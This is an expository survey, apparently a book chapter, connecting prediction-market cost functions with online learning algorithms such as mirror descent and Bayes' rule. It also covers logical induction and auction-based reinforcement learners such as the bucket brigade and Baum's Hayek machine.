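This is Follow the Regularized Leader, a family of algorithms that choose the weights with the lowest sum of past loss and a penalty. The penalty, or regulariser, R, stops the weights from changing too abruptly. For the logarithmic market maker, R is b Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is minus b times the entropy, so R is smallest when the weights are equal.

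Without a penalty, the learner would put all its weight on whichever hypothesis has the lowest total loss so far. Chen and Vaughan give an example in which two hypotheses have losses of ½ and 0 in the first round, then 0 and 1, then 1 and 0, and so on. From the second round on, the current leader always has a loss of 1, so the learner loses 100 over the next 100 rounds, while each hypothesis loses 50. Weighted Majority with a learning rate of 0.1 would lose about 51, because its weights stay close to one half. In market terms, the learner without a penalty has zero liquidity, so even a tiny trade can move a price from 0 to 1.

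A quadratic penalty, b Σ pᵢ², gives online gradient descent, which adds to and subtracts from weights instead of multiplying them. As long as no weight reaches zero, the change in a hypothesis's weight depends on how its loss compares with the average, not on its current weight. A hypothesis can therefore go from a weight of 0.001 to 0.1 in one good round. Its weight can also fall to exactly zero and later recover, whereas under Bayes' rule a weight of zero stays zero. The choice of regulariser therefore affects which hypotheses gain influence from the same sequence of losses.

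In *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010) asked what a market maker must be like to satisfy some reasonable conditions. One is path independence, meaning that splitting a purchase into parts doesn't change its total cost. This alone implies that a cost function exists. For a learner, path independence means that the weights depend on each hypothesis's total loss but not on the order of the losses. Another condition is that buying a contract never lowers its price, which makes the cost function convex. For a learner, this means that a hypothesis never gains weight because its own loss went up.

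### The mirror descent step

Follow the Regularized Leader looks back at the whole history. Mirror descent makes the same kind of trade-off one round at a time. Given old weights w and new losses ℓ, it chooses the new weights w′ that minimise

η Σ w′ᵢℓᵢ + D(w′, w),

where D is a divergence that measures how far the weights have moved. Suppose D is the KL divergence, Σ w′ᵢ ln(w′ᵢ/wᵢ), which is the divergence that comes from the entropy penalty. At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one hypothesis to another can't help, so the derivative ηℓᵢ + ln(w′ᵢ/wᵢ) + 1 must be the same for every i. This gives

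w′ᵢ ∝ wᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ),

which is the Weighted Majority update. If the loss is log loss, ℓᵢ = −ln pᵢ, and η is 1, then exp(−ηℓᵢ) is just pᵢ. The new weights are proportional to wᵢpᵢ, which is Bayes' rule.

In the three-bettor example, the hypotheses give an event probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and each has a weight of one third. If the event happens and the weights stay the same, the quantity being minimised is 0.842, all of it from the average loss. Moving all the weight to the 0.8 hypothesis cuts the loss to 0.223 but adds a divergence of 1.099, for a total of 1.322. The Bayesian weights of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 give the lowest possible total, 0.693.

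With a learning rate of ½, the weights would be 0.218, 0.345 and 0.437. Half-Kelly betting also slows learning, but it gives 0.233, 0.333 and 0.433. The results differ because lowering the learning rate takes a root of each hypothesis's probability, while fractional betting averages the probability with the price.

### A near miss: the gradient of the mixture's own loss

Bayes' rule is mirror descent on the hypotheses' individual log losses. The learner's forecast is the mixture, so one could instead use the mixture's log loss, −ln Σ wⱼpⱼ. Its derivative with respect to wᵢ is −pᵢ/m, where m is the mixture's probability for what happened. A mirror descent step with this gradient and the KL divergence is the exponentiated gradient update, which multiplies each weight wᵢ by exp(ηpᵢ/m) and then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

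In the three-bettor example, m is 0.5. With η = 1, the results are close to those of Bayes' rule but not the same:

| Hypothesis | pᵢ/m | Weight under Bayes' rule | Weight under exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.297 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.533 | 0.541 |

Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by pᵢ/m itself, while exponentiated gradient multiplies it by the exponential of pᵢ/m. When x = pᵢ/m is close to 1, exp(x − 1) is almost equal to x, so the two rules nearly agree if every hypothesis's forecast is close to the mixture's. They differ most on hypotheses that did very badly. If a hypothesis gave the event a probability of zero, Bayes' rule eliminates it, but exponentiated gradient leaves it with some weight.

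Over many rounds, the two rules can lead to different weights. Suppose again that the coin is fair and the hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.2 and 0.8, and that the 0.8 hypothesis has 90% of the weight. Under Bayes' rule, the ratio of its weight to the other's follows the random walk described earlier, with no pull in either direction. Under exponentiated gradient with η = 1, a head at these weights multiplies the ratio by 2.25 and a tail divides it by 10. The weights therefore tend to move back towards one half each, where the mixture's forecast is correct.

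This happens because a hypothesis's gradient depends on what the rest of the mixture predicts. If the mixture already leans towards heads, a hypothesis that leans towards tails is more useful. Exponentiated gradient therefore moves towards the best blend, as the batch payout rule did, while Bayes' rule moves towards the best single hypothesis. The difference matters for neural networks, where training usually follows the gradient of the loss on the network's combined output.

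### Traders with beliefs

So far, the trades could be anything. Suppose instead that they come from traders with their own beliefs. If these traders are risk-neutral and have plenty of money, each one moves the price in Hanson's market all the way to its own belief, so the price reflects only the last trader's belief. For the price to average many traders' beliefs, something must limit the size of each trade.

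In *Interpreting prediction markets* (Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid, 2012), wealth limits how much each trader buys. Traders arrive one at a time, each with a belief and a wealth drawn at random from fixed distributions. They are Kelly bettors, and they choose their purchase as if the current price applied to the whole order. At a price of 0.50, a trader with wealth 1 and a belief of 0.8 buys 1.2 contracts. This moves the price to 0.53 if the liquidity parameter b is 10, and to 0.77 if b is 1.

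Under these assumptions, the price follows stochastic mirror descent exactly. The descent is stochastic because each step uses one random trader, just as a learner might update on one training example at a time. The price is the parameter being learned, and the objective is the KL divergence from the traders' average belief to the price, which is smallest when the price equals that average.

This market doesn't select for accurate traders, because the event is settled only after trading ends, so they can't get richer and gain influence during trading. The price reflects the average belief whether or not that belief is accurate. With fixed liquidity, the price also never stops fluctuating. Frongillo and colleagues simulated traders who had each seen six flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Before the flips, the traders leaned slightly towards believing the coin was fair, which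 put their average belief after the flips at 0.586. Over 2,000 trades with b = 10, the price was far from 0.586 after almost every trade, but the running average of the prices stayed close to it.

They also drew beliefs from a US election survey. In one state, beliefs varied widely around an average of 0.26. With b = 1, the running average of the prices was a much better guide to the average belief than the latest price. With b = 10, the latest price was better early on. In a state where most people agreed, averaging the prices helped much less.

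Frongillo and colleagues suggest making the price settle by increasing liquidity in proportion to the square root of the number of trades, much as a learner might reduce its learning rate over time. Their results assume that traders don't plan ahead. If traders hold related information, one who does plan ahead may gain by trading misleadingly first and correcting the price later.

In *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (Hu and Storkey, 2014), traders' aversion to risk limits their trades. The same traders return many times and keep the contracts they have bought. Each trader gives its holdings a risk score and trades to minimise it. One extra unit of cash lowers the score by 1, so a payment to the market maker raises a trader's score by the amount paid. Every trade that lowers one trader's score therefore also lowers the sum of the market maker's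 cost function and the risk scores of everyone's contracts. The market as a whole minimises this sum even though no trader is trying to. If trading stops, the sum has reached at least a local minimum.

Because cash enters the score in this way, a trader's wealth doesn't affect what it buys. As with exponential utility, a trader who wins its bets gains no influence over the price. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) gives a more general proof that such markets converge, and shows that the final distribution of wealth is Pareto optimal, meaning that no trader could be better off without making another worse off.

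### Replacing the curve with a fee

Nueve and Waggoner limit trades with a fee. The cost of an ordinary trade is the current price times the number of contracts, plus slippage, which can be thought of as a fee that grows with the size of the trade. They replace the slippage with a simpler fee, (L/2)‖r‖², where r is the list of contracts in the trade and L is a constant large enough that the new fee is never below the slippage.

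A risk-neutral trader with belief μ, facing prices p, now chooses r to maximise

μ·r − p·r − (L/2)‖r‖².

The best choice is r = (μ − p)/L. This is a step of gradient descent on C(q) − μ·q, which is smallest where the price equals the trader's belief. Other ways of measuring the size of a trade give other versions of steepest descent.

Suppose b and L are both 1, the price of rain is 0.50 and every trader believes that rain has probability 0.8. The first three traders move the price to 0.65, 0.71 and 0.75. In Hanson's market, the first trader would have moved it to 0.80. Nueve and Waggoner proved that the price converges to the shared belief, but a single trade no longer shows what the trader believes. In return, the market maker collects at least as much money as in Hanson's market for any sequence of trades.

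The proof needs every trader to be risk-neutral, to ignore later trades and to hold the same belief. In simulations, the price also converged when traders had limited budgets, but more slowly when those budgets were small. Nueve and Waggoner suggest that traders with different beliefs, picked at random, would produce stochastic gradient descent, but they leave this for future work.

### Learning how much liquidity to provide

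Whoever runs a market maker has to choose b before knowing how much people will trade, and choosing a learning rate poses the same problem. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of b as another learning problem. Its market combines several cost functions with different levels of liquidity and gives more weight to those that have worked well. It scores each one on how far trades move its price and how much it might have to pay out. Higher liquidity reduces price movement but increases the possible payout. The hypotheses here are whole market makers rather than traders or contracts.

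By this measure, the resulting market does nearly as well as the best sequence of liquidity levels chosen in hindsight. However, changing the weights also changes the cost function between trades, which could let a trader make a guaranteed profit. The market charges an extra fee whenever one is needed to prevent this. Some drawback of this kind is hard to avoid. Cotton cites a proof that a market maker whose prices always sum to 1 can't have both path independence and liquidity that responds to trading.

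### Which predictors are markets

Cotton asks the reverse question of which prediction methods can be run as a market. The basic requirement is that no trader can guarantee a profit. Abernethy and colleagues had derived convex cost functions from a longer list of conditions, but Cotton shows that ruling out guaranteed profits doesn't alone require convexity. A path-independent market maker rules them out if the average price per contract in every possible trade lies within the range of possible payoffs.

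For example, a market maker might sell a first contract for 0.70 and a second for 0.30. The price falls after a purchase, but neither price offers a certain profit because both are between 0 and 1. A trader who believes the event has probability 0.55 won't buy just one contract, but will buy two, because together they cost 1.00 and are worth 1.10 on average. Nobody with a consistent belief would stop at one, so the market behaves as if each contract cost 0.50, which is the price under the closest convex cost function below the original. If someone buys a single contract by mistake, they overpay by 0.20, and the next trader can collect that amount.

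Cotton's result assumes a risk-neutral trader who makes one trade and has unlimited money. The difference would matter to a trader with only 0.80 to spend, who couldn't buy the pair.

A learner with a non-convex cost function could still have low regret, even though it could reduce a hypothesis's weight just after that hypothesis did well. Chen and Vaughan's general bound requires slowly changing prices and a limit on the market maker's loss. Convexity is needed only for the link to regularisers.

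If a market maker offers guaranteed profits, a large enough fee can remove them. With a price of 0.60 and a fee of 0.05 per contract, buyers pay 0.65 and sellers receive 0.55, so nobody with a belief between those values trades. Cotton notes that the lasso, a statistical method that sets small coefficients to exactly zero, uses the same formula. Ridge regression, which shrinks estimates towards zero, corresponds to an extra participant who always quotes zero. In the earlier thermometer example, a third participant quoting 0 with precision 1 would pull the joint quote down from 21 degrees to 15.75. Cotton stresses that the penalties match, but that this doesn't make the full statistical procedures equivalent.

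Several familiar methods don't fit. An average of thermometer readings is a market in one quantity, but in a regression with several inputs, each observation gives information about a combination of coefficients. The observations don't all correspond to a single price, so the market would need contracts on combinations or a network of market makers. Optimisers whose steps depend on the order of past gradients, such as those with momentum, break path independence. They correspond at best to market makers whose prices depend on the history of trades, which have weaker guarantees. Cotton leaves open whether prediction methods in general have a market form, but conjectures that a method does if it can be broken down into a network of cost functions.

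## Logical induction: a reasoner built as a market of programs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs a market for bets that anyone with enough computing time could settle without observing the world. A bet on the 87,653rd digit of π is of this kind, while a bet on rain is not. The traders are computer programs, and the prices are the probabilities that a reasoner gives to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

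### Uncertainty about logic

Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably assign probability 0.1 to its being a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from basic arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

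The usual argument for obeying probability theory has the same problem. The argument is that violating the theory exposes a reasoner to a Dutch book, a set of bets certain to lose money for whoever accepts it. But anyone who knows the digit can make a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't, so only a reasoner who knows all of mathematics is completely safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only against bettors with limited computing time.

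One possible use is in programs that reason about each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) considers a program that will cooperate with another if it can prove that the other will cooperate. While the first program is still looking for a proof, it could use a market price as its probability that the other will cooperate.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Each sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A theorem prover outputs more theorems each day. The algorithm then sets that day's share prices in four steps.

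**Traders.** On day n, a trader outputs a strategy that sets how many shares to buy or sell as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. An efficient trader runs in polynomial time, so its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For example, a trader could compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, which means the same thing. If the sentence is cheaper by 0.05, the trader buys 0.05 shares of it and sells 0.05 shares of the double negation, whatever the sentence is about.

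Orders must change continuously with prices, or the market may not clear. Suppose a sentence states that its own price today is below 0.50. If a trader buys a share at any price below 0.50 and sells one at 0.50 or above, no price clears the market. If its order instead shrinks continuously to zero as the price approaches 0.50, the market can clear at 0.50.

**The budgeter** caps each trader's losses. A share's value is unknown until the prover settles its sentence, so the budgeter checks every world, meaning every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that fits the theorems proved so far. Suppose a trader with a budget of 1 has bought one share for 0.40 and now orders two shares of another sentence at 0.50 each. In a world where both sentences are false, the trader has 0.60 left and the new order would lose 1.00. The budgeter cuts the order to 1.2 shares, which cost 0.60. It also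 blocks the trader's later orders, because the full order would have exceeded the budget.

**The trading firm.** The firm combines all efficient traders from a list. Trader number k joins on day k, and the firm runs one copy of it for each whole-number budget b, multiplying that copy's trades by a weight of 2^(−k−b). The weighted budgets add up to 2, so the copies can't lose more than 2 in total. If one copy could make unlimited money, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of it and lose at most 2 on the others, so it would make unlimited money too.

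**The market maker.** In the last step, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Consider a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Because orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm trades only by buying at 1 or selling at 0, and neither can make a profit. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the firm's gain on day n is at most 2^(−n) in every world. The firm's gains over all days therefore add up to less than 1.

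In an example with two traders, the first on the list buys 0.7 − m shares of a sentence at price m, and the second buys 0.2 − m, where a negative number is a sale. If no budget limits them, their total weights are 1/2 and 1/4. The firm's order is zero at m = 0.53, where the first trader buys 0.17 shares, the second sells 0.33, and their weighted trades cancel.

### The criterion and two of its consequences

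A trader exploits the market if its net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and all worlds consistent with the theorems known on each day. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and a reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is a logical inductor. The algorithm above meets it because an exploiting trader would make the firm's gains unlimited, but those gains never reach 1. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes this result as a precise version of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that no strategy can keep beating the market. It makes the same point about a related design in which traders bid to choose actions.

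A trader can profit from shares that never pay out, because the definition counts net worth in every open world. For example, a trader might buy 10 shares of one sentence at 0.20 and 10 shares of another at 0.30, for a total of 5. If the prover then shows that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least 10 in every open world. The trader has gained at least 5, even if the prover never settles either sentence.

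First, a logical inductor can price theorems near 1 long before their proofs are found. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Let the nth statement be that the program outputs one of these numbers on input n. Running the program on that input would prove the statement, but might take far more than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of the nth statement on day n nevertheless approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying shares in these statements cheaply and profit when the proofs were found. The prices of the three possible outputs also approach a sum of 1, even if no efficient method can predict which output is correct.

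The second consequence concerns facts that look random. If no efficient method can predict very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10. Suppose the price of such sentences stayed at 0.07. A simple trader could order one share if the price is 0.08 or lower, a fraction of a share between 0.08 and 0.09, and nothing above that, waiting for the prover to settle each digit before buying again. After 1,000 shares it would have spent 70 and received about 100, and its profit would keep growing. Since no trader can keep profiting like this forever, the price has to rise to about 0.09, and traders with narrower margins push it up to 0.10.

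The proof also limits how long the algorithm can keep making this mistake. The firm gains less than 1 and its other copies lose at most 2, so a copy with weight w gains less than 3/w. If our trader is number 10 on the list and needs a budget of 10 to survive its losing streaks, its gain is limited to about 3.1 million. At 0.03 per share, the algorithm can misprice at most about 105 million digits.

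### Traders as partial hypotheses

The trader in the π example relies on one fact about the prices and makes no predictions about geometry, prime numbers or even whether any particular digit is a 7. A hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture must give a probability to everything the learner observes, and this requirement can stop the mixture from learning simple patterns.

Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s has a 1 in every even position, while the odd positions look random. Hypothesis A predicts the 1s in the even positions with certainty and gives 0.5 to each outcome in the odd ones. Hypothesis B predicts every odd position correctly and with certainty, but gives 0.5 to a 1 in each even position. They start with equal weights. Each odd position doubles B's weight relative to A's, and each even position halves it. The mixture therefore gives a 1 a probability of 2/3 at every even position and never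 improves, even though A is always right there. If B gave 0.6 instead of 0.5 to a 1 in the even positions, B's share of the weight would approach 1, and the mixture's forecast for those positions would approach 0.6.

Neither hypothesis is true of the whole sequence, but each predicts half of it correctly. The mixture can't use this because A loses as much weight at the odd positions as it gains at the even ones. If A could accept the market price at odd positions, it would neither gain nor lose there. Its wealth would grow relative to B's at every even position, and the price would become correct at both even and odd positions.

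A trader in a logical inductor can do this because it takes the current prices as input and trades only when there is something to correct. Garrabrant and colleagues summarise the idea as ["Keep the experts small"]. No trader needs to describe all of mathematics correctly, so the market can learn a pattern without including a true hypothesis.

### Does the Kelly-Bayes identity survive?

Garrabrant and colleagues cite the Kelly market as a model for theirs, but their traders' weights don't follow Bayes' rule as Kelly bettors' wealth does. In the two-trader example, Kelly bettors with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.2 and with two-thirds and one-third of the money would also produce a price of 0.53. If the sentence turned out to be true, the same beliefs about another sentence would produce a price of 0.64. The two traders in the firm keep their weights of 1/2 and 1/4, so if they place the same orders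 for another sentence, its price will be 0.53 again. A trader's influence changes only if its own program changes the size of its orders or if the budgeter limits them.

Wealth also now depends on how unsettled sentences turn out. A trader that has bought 10 shares of a sentence at 0.20 is up by 8 in worlds where the sentence is true and down by 2 in worlds where it is false. Bayes' rule requires a single weight for each hypothesis, and the trader's wealth can't provide one until the prover settles the sentence.

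The identity holds again if we restrict the market to Kelly bettors and settle every sentence before the next one opens. A trader's fixed weight multiplied by its current wealth then behaves like a Bayesian weight. Even in the full market, a single trader can reinvest its winnings this way. If trader number 10 starts with a budget of 1 and stakes the Kelly fraction on the mispriced digits, its wealth grows exponentially, so it reaches its limit after about 1,400 digits, compared with 105 million for the trader that always buys one share.

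The accounting behind the regret bound still holds in general. In both markets, a trader's winnings have a limit because they must come from others' losses, and the limit is inversely proportional to the trader's weight.

A logical inductor that was not built as a market can also be described as one. We pair each efficient trader whose losses are limited with a second trader that takes the other side of all its bets at the inductor's prices. The logical induction criterion limits what the first trader can win, so the second never runs out of money, and the market clears at those prices. But we need to know the prices to define the second trader, so this description doesn't explain how the inductor arrived at them.

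### Evidence as a trader with money

In Bayesian updating, a hypothesis gives probabilities, while evidence is an observation whose probability jumps to 1. This works poorly when the evidence comes from a witness who may be mistaken. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, uses the logical inductor's market to treat both hypotheses and evidence as traders.

Demski starts by replacing the judge who settles the bets with a trader who has unlimited money and offers $1 for every share of a true sentence. Weaker evidence is a trader who has less money, or who stops pushing the price before it reaches 0 or 1. For example, the price of "it rained last night" is 0.50 in a market of Kelly bettors, and a witness who holds a quarter of the money reports rain with 0.9 confidence. The price rises to 0.60. If it didn't rain, the witness is left with about 6% of the money, and the same report on another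 night would raise the price only from 0.50 to 0.53. The witness's report is therefore both evidence for the other traders and a prediction that later evidence can count against.

Giving a trader unlimited money is safe only under certain conditions. The theorem prover never reverses a verdict, so it only moves money from those who bet wrongly to those who bet correctly. A judge that bought at 1 and later sold at 0.5 would lose 0.5 on every share to whoever took the other side. Demski also considers traders that keep the price of every simple sentence above some minimum, as a form of Occam's razor. These traders might be safe with unlimited money on their own, but not alongside the prover, because the prover will refute some simple sentences.

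This account explains how trust in a witness can change, but not how much money the witness should start with. A Bayesian faces much the same question when choosing starting weights.

### Speed, limits and the order of the list

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use. To test a single list of prices for 30 unrelated sentences, the market maker may have to check about a billion worlds, and it may have to test a huge number of lists. There is also no computable limit on how long a given theorem's price takes to come close to 1. If there were, we could find out whether any sentence is a theorem by checking its price against a series of deadlines, which is known to be impossible for theories that can describe computer programs.

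A more serious criticism is that the criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day. Each efficient trader's winnings must eventually stop growing, but there is no date by which this must be true of all of them. If a programmer cut the list off after a trillion traders, the prices for the first trillion days would be the same, but most of the theorems would no longer apply. Critics compare this to solving an equation by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order, which is a poor method even though some guess will eventually come as close to the answer as we like.

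Defenders reply that every learner has some version of this problem. A Bayesian mixture also learns slowly if the right hypothesis starts with very little weight, and no method can tell two patterns apart before they differ. Defenders also say that the list needn't be arbitrary, since we could put short programs first. They add that the algorithm has limits on its mistakes, such as the 3/w limit, much like the regret bounds of online learning.

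These replies are a better defense of the general approach than of the published algorithm. There are about 10¹⁵ programs of 50 bits, so even on a list ordered by length, a typical one would join after about 10¹⁵ days, with a weight of around 2 to the power of −10¹⁵. Weighting programs by length instead of position would give such a program far more weight. The proof would still work as long as the weights had a finite sum and only finitely many traders joined each day.

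Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction, an ideal Bayesian mixture of all computable hypotheses. No computer can run that mixture, but its basic method of rewarding accurate experts and penalising complex ones is common in machine learning. They suggest trying a small set of fast traders in a limited domain and finding prices by gradient descent instead of exhaustive search, but they leave open whether this would work. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), a recent attempt in this direction, trains language models against bettors with limited abilities.

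### Traders that distort early prices

The list contains every efficient program, so some traders will contain a model of the market maker and trade in ways that mislead the others. The fixed hypotheses of a Bayesian mixture don't do this. How much harm could such a trader do?

A single trader could distort prices a lot early on. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days. We could set every price to zero on day 23 and the criterion would still hold. In the algorithm itself, only a few traders are active in the first days, so those at the top of the list largely decide the prices. If only one trader trades on a false sentence, buying below 0.90 and selling above it, the market maker will settle near 0.90 because the firm doesn't trade at that price. The trader has then moved the price without spending anything.

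Once other traders bet against the distortion, maintaining it costs money. After weighting, the copies of trader number 1 can lose at most 1 in total, plus whatever they have won elsewhere, and those winnings are also limited. In the mixture of A and B, hypothesis B could forever offset its errors on the even positions with its successes on the odd ones. In the logical inductor, such winnings run out because the prices of the odd positions also become correct. The criterion therefore rules out any permanent distortion that an efficient trader could profit from correcting.

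The criterion doesn't rule out distortions that no efficient trader can detect. It also puts few limits on the prices of sentences that the prover will never settle. These prices must stay away from 0 and 1 in the long run, but a trader that buys shares in such a sentence and never sells them could raise its price permanently, since no proof will ever show that the trader was wrong. Finally, the market may correct a price too late. Someone could have used the prices on day 23 to make a decision before the market corrected them, and the inductor would still meet the criterion.

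## Agents whose parts bid for the right to act

A logical inductor sets probabilities but does not choose actions. A learner that acts must also decide which of its components controls the next step, and some designs decide this by auction. Each component is a hypothesis that recommends an action, and the highest bidder acts. Because the programmer writes the market explicitly, researchers can see what happens when a component makes money without helping the learner.

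The main difficulty is giving a share of the reward to components that did something useful early on. In reinforcement learning, where a learner improves by collecting rewards, the reward may come only after hundreds of actions.

### The bucket brigade

John Holland's bucket brigade, published in 1985, passes money backwards along a chain of bids. Schmidhuber (1989), in *A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks*, describes how it works. The hypotheses are rules, each with a condition, an action and a strength that serves as its money. Every rule whose condition matches the current situation bids its strength times the number of details its condition specifies, times a small constant. A rule with a strength of 100 and three details would bid 6 if the constant were 0.02. The highest bidders act, and they pay their bids to the rules that set up the situation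 one step earlier. When the system does something useful, an outside critic adds to the strength of the rules active at that moment.

Suppose a task has two steps, opening a door and taking a prize worth 10. One rule, the opener, can do the first step, and another, the taker, can do the second. Each starts with a strength of 20 and bids a tenth of its strength. On the first attempt, the taker pays 2 to the opener and collects 10, so its strength rises to 28. On the second attempt, the taker bids 2.8 and the opener still bids 2, so the opener makes its first profit. The taker's strength levels off at 100, where its bid equals the reward. By then the opener receives 10 on every attempt, although opening the door itself earns no reward.

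### Paying the previous owner or sharing the reward

Partway through this process, the opener might bid 3 and the taker 6. If one rule acts at a time and pays its bid to the previous winner, the opener gains 3 and the taker gains 4.

In Holland's system, however, several rules can be active at once, and they usually share the reward. Suppose an idle rule also responds to the open door, bids 1 and does nothing. The opener now receives both bids, but the taker and the idle rule get only 5 each from the prize:

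| Rule | Profit if the winner pays the previous owner | Profit if active rules share the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opener | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 |
| Taker | 10 − 6 = 4 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Idle rule | 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The idle rule profits while the taker, which does the work, loses money. The taker could survive by bidding less than 5, but with four idle rules its share would fall to 2, and if it bid too low it might lose its place. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, call this a tragedy of the commons, because any rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action does harm. They report that systems of Holland's type rarely maintained stable chains of more than a few rules.

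The idle rule is a fixed hypothesis, and the payment scheme selects for it even if the rule contains no information about the scheme.

### Conserving money

Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, point out a second flaw in Holland's system, which is that it can create money from nothing and so may cause inflation. For example, when it replaces a bankrupt rule, the new rule starts with money that no other rule paid.

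In 1987, Schmidhuber designed the first systems in which money entered only as reward and left only through consumption. His neural version of the bucket brigade, from 1989, applies the same principle to the weights of a network. Units compete in groups, and only the winner in each group becomes active. A connection that helps activate a winner gives up a fraction of its contribution, 0.5% in the experiments, to the connections that activated its sending unit one step earlier. The total weight stays constant except for rewards, which add weight, and losses at the input units, which have no earlier connections to receive it.

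In 20 runs, the network learned to tell whether exactly one of two inputs was on after seeing each of the four input patterns about 155 times on average. A few more rounds of training could ruin most of these solutions, and reaching a stable one took about 674 presentations of each pattern. Schmidhuber also noted that nobody had proved that the original bucket brigade must work as intended.

According to Kwee and colleagues, even with money conserved, components in one of the 1987 designs could steal money from others and use it for a while without helping the system.

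### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum's Hayek machine adds property rights. Its components are small computer programs, each with its own wealth, and each auction has four steps:

1. Every program simulates its actions on the current state of the world and estimates how valuable the result would be.
2. It bids this estimate or its entire wealth, whichever is lower.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and carries out its actions.
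4. The new owner keeps any reward from the world, then receives the winning bid in the next auction.

This design follows three principles: everything has an owner, every trade is voluntary, and one program's payment is another's income. The first winner is an exception to the third principle because it has no previous owner to pay, so its bid leaves the system. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays the bid to itself.

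These rules remove the idle rule's profit. To own the world after the door opens, the idle rule must outbid the taker, say by paying 7. It does nothing, so the world is worth no more than before, and the taker still offers only 6. The idle rule can either sell at a loss or keep the world and earn nothing.

Programs that become rich enough create mutated copies of themselves, give them starting money and take a share of their profits, typically a tenth. The system removes a program when its wealth falls below its starting capital. A small tax on computing time favours fast programs. Baum argued in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* that prices in such a market learn to estimate future reward, and that a new program can enter only if it has a higher expected utility than its direct competitors. The second claim holds only if the existing programs bid sensibly. If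 one overbids, another can profit from its mistake without earning any reward from the world, at least until the overbidder goes broke.

In one solution to a sliding-car puzzle, the winning bids in five successive auctions were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, and the reward was 13. The first three winners made a profit. A single program won the last two auctions and lost about 0.7, because its first winning bid, 13.7, was higher than the reward. It survived by profiting on other puzzles.

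A program's wealth only caps its bid, whereas in a market of Kelly bettors, wealth determines influence. When Kwee and colleagues ran a version of the machine on a small maze, eight programs survived. All of them bid 100, but their wealth ranged from about 104 to 951. The richest had no more influence in an auction than the poorest, because each had enough to cover its bid.

### Stacking blocks

Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on a block-stacking task. It had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time among three other stacks, then declare that it had finished. It received a reward only if the whole copy was correct.

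The machine solved virtually all problems with 100-block stacks when it had a built-in function that counted how many blocks were already correct from the bottom up. The best run solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block stacks and three colours. Hundreds of programs acted in sequence on each large problem, often taking tens of actions each. A neural network trained by a standard reinforcement learning method managed only eight blocks, even with the counting function and an easier version of the task.

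The programs evolved into three types without being assigned jobs. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy, about a thousand "stackers" tried different ways to add correct ones, and "closers" declared the task finished. Each program's bid was roughly a constant times the number of correct blocks its actions would leave, plus another constant. Cleaners had a higher second constant, so they won when few blocks were correct. Once the wrong blocks were gone, the stacker that made the most progress won.

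Much of this success depended on the counting function. Without it, the machine learned an approximation of it and solved stacks of about 50 blocks. After Baum and Durdanovic added an instruction that chose randomly between two pieces of code, the machine learned the exact function, but that code ran slowly, and after a week the machine reliably solved only 20-block problems.

Control experiments tested the property rules. In one, the system chose each winner at random, with probability proportional to its bid, so an owner could lose the world to a lower bidder. This version never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with the counting function. When a bug or a deliberate change let programs create money, they exploited it and stopped cooperating on the task. When taxes removed money too quickly, the programs became nearly random.

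These results support the claim that payment rules matter, but the machine was also fragile in other ways. Baum and Durdanovic had reported that a later version could learn to solve stacks of any height, but when Kwee and colleagues rebuilt it, it typically stalled at five blocks. Given a complete set of five rules, it reached a height of 30 within 1,000 problems. Letting those rules create unmutated copies of themselves slowed it down, probably because the newcomers always won the auctions. The rebuilt version differed from the original in some details, including a fixed reward, so these findings don't refute the original result, but they do suggest that sound property rules are not enough to make such a market stable.

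### Second-price auctions

A winner in the Hayek machine pays its own bid, so it would profit more by bidding less than the right to act is worth to it, and only competition prevents this. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

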